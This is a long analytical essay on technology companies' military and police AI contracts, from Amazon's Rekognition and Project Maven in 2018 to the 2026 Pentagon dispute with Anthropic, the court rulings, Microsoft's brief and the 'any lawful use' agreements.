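Three months before Wired25, a reporter at the Aspen Security Forum asked Teresa Carlson, who led AWS's business with governments, whether Amazon had any red lines for defense work. "We have not drawn any lines there," Carlson answered, according to The Intercept (2018). She said the company "unwaveringly" supported law enforcement, defense and intelligence agencies, and that the government should have the most advanced tools so that adversaries did not get ahead. Leaked emails that the outlet obtained indicated that Amazon had handled "some work loads" for Project Maven.

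Carlson admitted that Amazon often did not "know everything they're actually utilizing the tool for." The same lack of knowledge had been a reason for Google to withdraw from JEDI, but Amazon's Jassy told the documentary program Frontline in September 2019 that "the people that use the technology have to be responsible for it."

Amazon did have some limits, and they went a little further than the law. Carlson mentioned "ethical-use rights" that would let the company take its technology back from a customer who used it illegally. Jassy told Frontline that Amazon would sell face recognition to any foreign government that US law allowed it to do business with. But he said it would cut off a customer from all of AWS in "documented cases" of breaking the law or of what Amazon itself considered an infringement of civil liberties (Boghani, 2020, *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law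 Enforcement*). Jassy was speaking of "customers of any sort," so this policy nominally covers the Pentagon too.

It is unclear how a case of misuse would come to be documented. Jassy said that in two and a half years nobody had reported any misuse of the face recognition service by police. That is weak evidence of good behavior if Amazon often doesn't know what its customers are doing. The people affected may not know either. Boghani describes a man facing drug charges in Florida who learned that face recognition had identified him only when he questioned the detectives under oath. Someone filmed abroad by a drone for an analyst on a classified network is even less likely to report misuse to Amazon.

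### The employees' protest and Amazon's answer

Amazon's employees had begun protesting before Bezos spoke, mostly about the company's work with police. In June 2018 more than 100 of them, including senior engineers, signed a letter to Bezos about Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, which Business Insider published. They asked Amazon to stop selling the service to law enforcement, to tell the public which agencies used its products and how, and to stop hosting Palantir, whose software helped Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find and deport people. They cited IBM, whose machines had helped Hitler's government, and wrote that "it was too late" by the time people understood IBM's role.

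The following month the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a set of police mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were people of color, who made up about 20 percent of Congress. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the software's confidence threshold too low for the results to mean much.

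By October more than 450 employees had signed a letter with similar demands. Days after Wired25, one of them published an anonymous post on Medium, which verified the writer's identity. In a passage quoted by Business Insider, the employee wrote that Bezos had acknowledged possible misuse but "suggested we wait for society's 'immune response'" instead of explaining what Amazon would do. Bezos had used that phrase about social media, so the writer was applying it more broadly than he had. Still, Amazon had defended Rekognition similarly that spring. In a statement reproduced by Packt Hub, the company asked people to imagine being unable to buy a computer because someone might use one illegally.

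The June letter did not mention the Pentagon, and Bezos's argument does not answer the letter. The need to defend the country from foreign enemies is no reason to sell face recognition to a county sheriff. Only his point about the authority of leaders applies to the face recognition sales, and it does not show that they were right.

According to the anonymous writer, the October letter had met with "radio silence." Management answered at a company meeting in November, when someone asked what Amazon was doing about the concerns. Bezos passed the question to Andy Jassy, who said that opinions would vary widely among more than 500,000 employees, and that Rekognition was helping to stop human trafficking and reunite missing children with their parents. He said Amazon would cut off access for customers who broke its terms or violated people's constitutional rights, and would obey any rules the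 government made. BuzzFeed News published the transcript in *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*.

Jassy, who ran the business in question, defended the product on its merits, which Bezos had not done in his remarks about unpopular decisions. An employee told BuzzFeed News that it was hard to trust a safeguard that worked only "post-mortem and through the Terms of Service." In May 2019 shareholders voted down two proposals, a non-binding one to bar sales of the technology to government agencies and another to study its effects on rights and privacy.

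### Bezos's interest in the outcome

Bezos had much to gain from military contracts. AWS was the favorite for JEDI and brought in more than half of Amazon's operating income in 2018. It had held a $600 million cloud contract with the CIA since 2013. A few days before Wired25, Blue Origin, his rocket company, had won a $500 million contract to develop a launcher for national security satellites.

Bezos also had unusual access to Pentagon leaders. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a joint investigation for Fortune and ProPublica, reported that he nearly joined the Defense Innovation Board, the Pentagon's advisory panel. Defense Secretary James Mattis was due to swear him in at Amazon's headquarters in August 2017. The Pentagon canceled the ceremony hours beforehand, after an ethics official pointed out that Bezos had not completed the background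 check for a security clearance. Amazon said it had been told that he did not need one. Mattis visited anyway, talked with Bezos for about an hour, and heard AWS executives pitch their cloud.

In January 2018, as the department was finishing its draft specifications for JEDI, Mattis and Bezos had a private dinner in Washington. Sally Donnelly, an adviser to Mattis whose consulting firm had worked for Amazon, organized it. AWS said the dinner had nothing to do with JEDI.

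The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) examined these contacts and found no evidence that Mattis had favored Amazon, noting that he had also met leaders from Microsoft, Google, Apple and Oracle. It also cleared Donnelly. It did find that Deap Ubhi, a Pentagon product manager, had worked on JEDI's early stages while negotiating a job with Amazon and had lied about it, but concluded that this gave Amazon no advantage. According to The Intercept (2021), two Republican members of Congress faulted the inspector general for overlooking that Donnelly received a payment from the sale of her firm in the same month that she and Mattis dined with the buyer and Carlson.

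Access to the Pentagon does not by itself explain why Bezos supported working with it. Google had at least as much access as Amazon. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, led the Pentagon's innovation board and toured military bases with it, but Google still withdrew from Maven and JEDI.

Bezos's financial interest matters most where listeners have to take his word. He predicted that the country would be in trouble without big technology companies, but offered no evidence. The prediction deserves less weight because he was the man most likely to win the contract, and better support would have to come from people with less to gain. The rest of his argument does not depend on trusting him. Anyone can judge for themselves whether the United States needs defending and whether executives should overrule their staff.

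Bezos repeated the argument in December 2019, after the Pentagon had chosen Microsoft, which is some evidence that he believed it. But he still had business reasons to make it, since Amazon was asking a court to reopen the bidding, Blue Origin was competing for more Air Force launches, and the audience that applauded him included many of the officials who award such contracts.

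## Where the companies disagreed and what later events show

Bezos warned in 2018 that the country would be in trouble if its big technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon. Two companies have since left important military AI work. Google chose to give up Project Maven, and in 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, after the company refused to drop two restrictions on their use. These departures test some of the claims on which Google, Microsoft and Amazon disagreed.

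### What the military loses when a company refuses

ECS Federal, Maven's main contractor, stayed on the program after Google left. Google had worked through ECS, which says it has held a prime role on Maven since 2017. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all competed for the work that Google won, according to PBS News Hour, so the Pentagon knew of other interested companies. The Pentagon's inspector general counted three Maven contracts with ECS between September 2018 and February 2020, as well as one with a company called MORSE and an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University, according to Tech Inquiry's *DNL DataFusion*.

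Google did not leave Maven completely either. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email that Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, sent to staff shortly before the contract lapsed. It said that an unnamed technology company would take over the image recognition work and run some of it on "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform." Walker specified that this meant basic computing, not Google's AI services, and said that Google's ethics review had approved the new vendor. The arrangement fits the AI Principles' leniency toward general-purpose tools. It fits less well with Google's worry about unknown uses under JEDI, since Google knew that at least some of this computing power was for Maven.

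Microsoft and Amazon seem to have picked up part of the work. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who founded the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, used federal spending records to trace the subcontractors on ECS's Maven contracts. His *Easy as PAI* (2021) lists Microsoft, AWS and Palantir among them. Microsoft's subcontracts came to $30 million and Amazon's to $20 million, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*. Microsoft began in 2019 and Amazon in 2020, Data Center Dynamics reported. These subcontracts do not mention Maven, but others under the same ECS deals do, so it is a fairly strong inference that the money paid for Maven work. Palantir's role is much clearer. In May 2024 one of its subsidiaries won a five-year, $480 million Army contract for the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of the program, according to GovCon Wire.

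On this evidence, Google's refusal did not deprive the military of the technology, though it may still have done some harm. Contract records do not show how well the replacement software worked or how much time the Pentagon lost in the handover, so Robert Work's claim that Google's withdrawal would lead to deaths remains untested.

Anthropic's removal is better evidence of how long a replacement takes. Unlike Google, Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon, but the department still had to replace a supplier it relied on. On 6 March 2026 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the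 rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon needed more than six months even though it was in a hurry and had several willing suppliers.

That delay is the best support so far for Bezos's warning. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model," so a sudden withdrawal by Anthropic could have left classified users without a ready substitute. But he called this reliance a mistake in itself, and his remedy was to buy from several companies. Google and Microsoft had given the Pentagon much the same advice about cloud computing in 2017. If the Pentagon can protect itself by using more than one supplier, it is hard to argue that any one company has a duty to sell.

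It is less clear whether the military ended up with worse tools. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than both, but he was defending his own department's decision. An unnamed official told Vincent that Claude, used at home, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform for lacking features such as agents and access to email, and did not say its models were worse.

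### The Anthropic dispute

Smith argued in 2018 that a company that leaves the military market loses its chance to influence the rules. Anthropic stayed in the market and tried to set two rules by contract. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion.

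In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, meaning suppliers could not forbid any legal use. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The next day the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk," and on 9 March Anthropic sued.

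Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.

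On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This is the strongest argument against letting suppliers set limits, because a commander in the middle of an operation cannot stop to negotiate with a vendor. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her point is persuasive on the ordinary meaning of the term, because Anthropic, unlike a saboteur who hides a defect, had told its customer in advance what it would not allow, and the customer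 was free to buy something else.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse (2026) therefore predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would probably rehear this case too.

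All this counts against the stronger version of Smith's claim. Anthropic supplied the only model the Pentagon relied on, which gave it about as much bargaining power as a supplier can have, yet it could not keep two restrictions. Smith could answer that he promised only to take part in the debate, and that Anthropic lost its place because it insisted on a veto. But a three-day deadline to accept a standard clause left little room for debate.

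OpenAI's experience is more favorable to Smith's position. It negotiated its own terms with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal and published some of the language. How much it gained is disputed. A letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026) cites an analysis by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which found that nothing in the published wording on autonomous weapons constrained the Pentagon. The group remained concerned after OpenAI said it would amend the contract.

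### Microsoft's brief

Microsoft filed a proposed friend-of-the-court brief in Lin's court on 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued. Microsoft (2026) said that it had long believed in "the strong defense of the United States" and wanted the people who defend the country to have the country's best technology, "including from Microsoft." Smith had used almost the same words in 2018. This time, Microsoft also named uses that it thought were wrong. It said that AI should not conduct "domestic mass surveillance" and that no machine should be able to start a war by itself.

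Employees had asked Smith for such a list in 2018 and had not received one. The two items resemble Anthropic's, but the one on weapons is much narrower. Anthropic objected to machines that kill without human control. A drone that picks and attacks its own targets in a war people have already started would break Anthropic's rule but not Microsoft's. The surveillance item protects only civilians at home, so it is also narrower than the rule Microsoft had applied to the Israeli intelligence unit six months earlier, which protected civilians in general.

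Most of the brief concerns cost. Microsoft pointed out that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but its contractors no time. Contractors would have to search their products for Anthropic's technology, rebuild whatever depended on it, and in some cases ask the Pentagon to change contracts or grant waivers. Microsoft also noted that the law defines a supply chain risk by what an "adversary" might do, and that the government had never publicly used it against an American company. The government had publicly issued only one such order under related powers, against a foreign firm. Microsoft warned that some companies might stop working with the government if officials could turn a contract dispute into a security finding.

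That warning is striking because Microsoft's chief executive had said in 2019 that the company would not withhold technology from elected institutions. Microsoft was now telling a court that other companies might reasonably do so, for a reason the government would have given them.

Microsoft had its own money at stake because it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the Pentagon and other customers. It told the court that the designation affected it directly, though it gave no figures. It asked Lin for a temporary pause so that the two sides could negotiate, not for a ruling that Anthropic's restrictions were right, and said the sides already agreed on "core issues." The brief is therefore better evidence of what Microsoft wanted to protect as a contractor than of what it would refuse to do as a supplier. It does give Smith's argument some support, because Microsoft's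 contracts gave the company practical knowledge of the harm and gave the judge an obvious reason to listen. Lin eventually struck down the designation that Microsoft had complained about, but the other designation still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

### The agreements of 1 May

Seven weeks after Microsoft filed its brief, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "any lawful use." They included Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as well as Nvidia, Oracle, Musk's company and the start-up Reflection AI. OpenAI had accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026).

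On paper, the agreements ended the disagreement of 2018, because Google had now accepted the same broad standard as the two companies that had criticized refusals like its own. Microsoft's signature is harder to reconcile with its brief. Microsoft had called its two limits "consistent with the law," but such limits can still be stricter than the law. Unless the law already forbids everything they cover, a contract that allows every lawful use would permit some of what Microsoft had said AI should not do, if Microsoft did not obtain an exception.

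The companies also signed after seeing what happened to Anthropic. As Fortune pointed out, Google could argue that refusing the Pentagon's language now carried serious legal and business risks. The agreements are therefore weak evidence that the companies had come to believe the standard was right. They are also weak evidence that the companies influenced the rules, because Hegseth had set the main rule in January, before the negotiations that led to the agreements.

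Pentagon officials also hoped the agreements would push Anthropic "to drop its reservations," according to a New York Times report that Warren quotes. The Pentagon, as the customer, was encouraging the race to the bottom that Microsoft's employees had warned of in 2018.

### Governments, companies and staff

Nadella said elected institutions should decide how the military uses AI. The events of 2026 show how much that leaves open, because the institutions disagreed with one another. Hegseth, whom an elected president had appointed, set the "any lawful use" standard by directive. Two courts then reached different conclusions about his power to exclude a company that resisted it. Both courts were ruling on what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, not on whether the military should use AI for surveillance or autonomous killing.

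On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Nadella, AWS chief Matt Garman and the heads of five other companies that had signed in May. She agreed that American troops should have every possible advantage, but objected that "any lawful use" lets the Pentagon do anything it can plausibly argue is legal. She argued that this was dangerous under Hegseth, who she said had all but eliminated the department's safeguards against civilian harm, and under a president who had spoken of using the military against an "enemy from within."

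Warren asked eleven questions and wanted answers by 20 July. She requested the signed agreements and asked whether they allowed domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, whether they covered intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, and whether they ruled out support for immigration enforcement. She also asked how much of the military's queries and results the companies' security-cleared staff could see, and whether a company could stop a use that its safety team thought was unacceptable. Google had wanted this kind of assurance about JEDI.

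Nadella's principle depends on elected representatives being able to set limits, which they cannot do well without knowing what the executive has bought and on what terms. A Pentagon official could fairly object that one senator does not represent all of Congress, and that disclosing some contract terms would reveal military capabilities to enemies. Microsoft could still follow its principle more closely by supporting their disclosure to Congress, in a classified setting if necessary.

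The case for letting companies decide is stronger for restrictions on autonomous weapons than for restrictions on surveillance. A developer has tested its model and may know better than a general how often the model makes mistakes, so Anthropic drew on real expertise when it said Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Anthropic has no comparable expertise on how much surveillance a free country should tolerate. Its executives had a political opinion on that question, which may well be right, but Nadella's objection to "arbitrary action by a single company" has some force here. The objection would be stronger if Anthropic had tried to stop the Pentagon from buying surveillance software elsewhere, rather than only declining to supply its own.

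Employees have less influence over military work than they did in 2018, at least at Google. Their protest that year helped end the Maven contract. When Google's classified agreement became known in April 2026, management told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the military and would continue, Fortune reported. One of Google's arguments was that its competitors had agreed to the same terms. It could have made a weaker version of that argument in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft were competing for the same business. The threat of a government penalty is new, and it gives managers a reason to resist their staff that is unrelated to the merits of the work.

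Employees can object to how their own work is used without claiming to speak for the public, and this history doesn't show that they were wrong. But Maven's later contracts suggest that a successful protest at one company mostly changes who does the work, and staff without a security clearance can't monitor a classified network afterwards.

### What the contracts leave unknown

Neither the Pentagon nor the companies had released the full May agreements when Warren wrote. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Microsoft had written its two limits into its contract, whether Google or Amazon had obtained any of their own, or whether any of the three could suspend a use it considered abusive. Outsiders might not learn much even from a published prohibition, because its effect depends largely on who interprets words like "surveillance" and who can check compliance.

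Public information about Maven has also shrunk. According to Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, the Pentagon deleted the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts. These contracts included a $142 million Maven contract with ECS, codenamed Pavement, one of the three whose subcontractors Poulson had traced. A defense official cited two exemptions in federal purchasing rules, one for information that is classified or would compromise national security and another for agencies that the rules do not cover, but would not name the agency. Tech Inquiry has kept copies of the deleted records.
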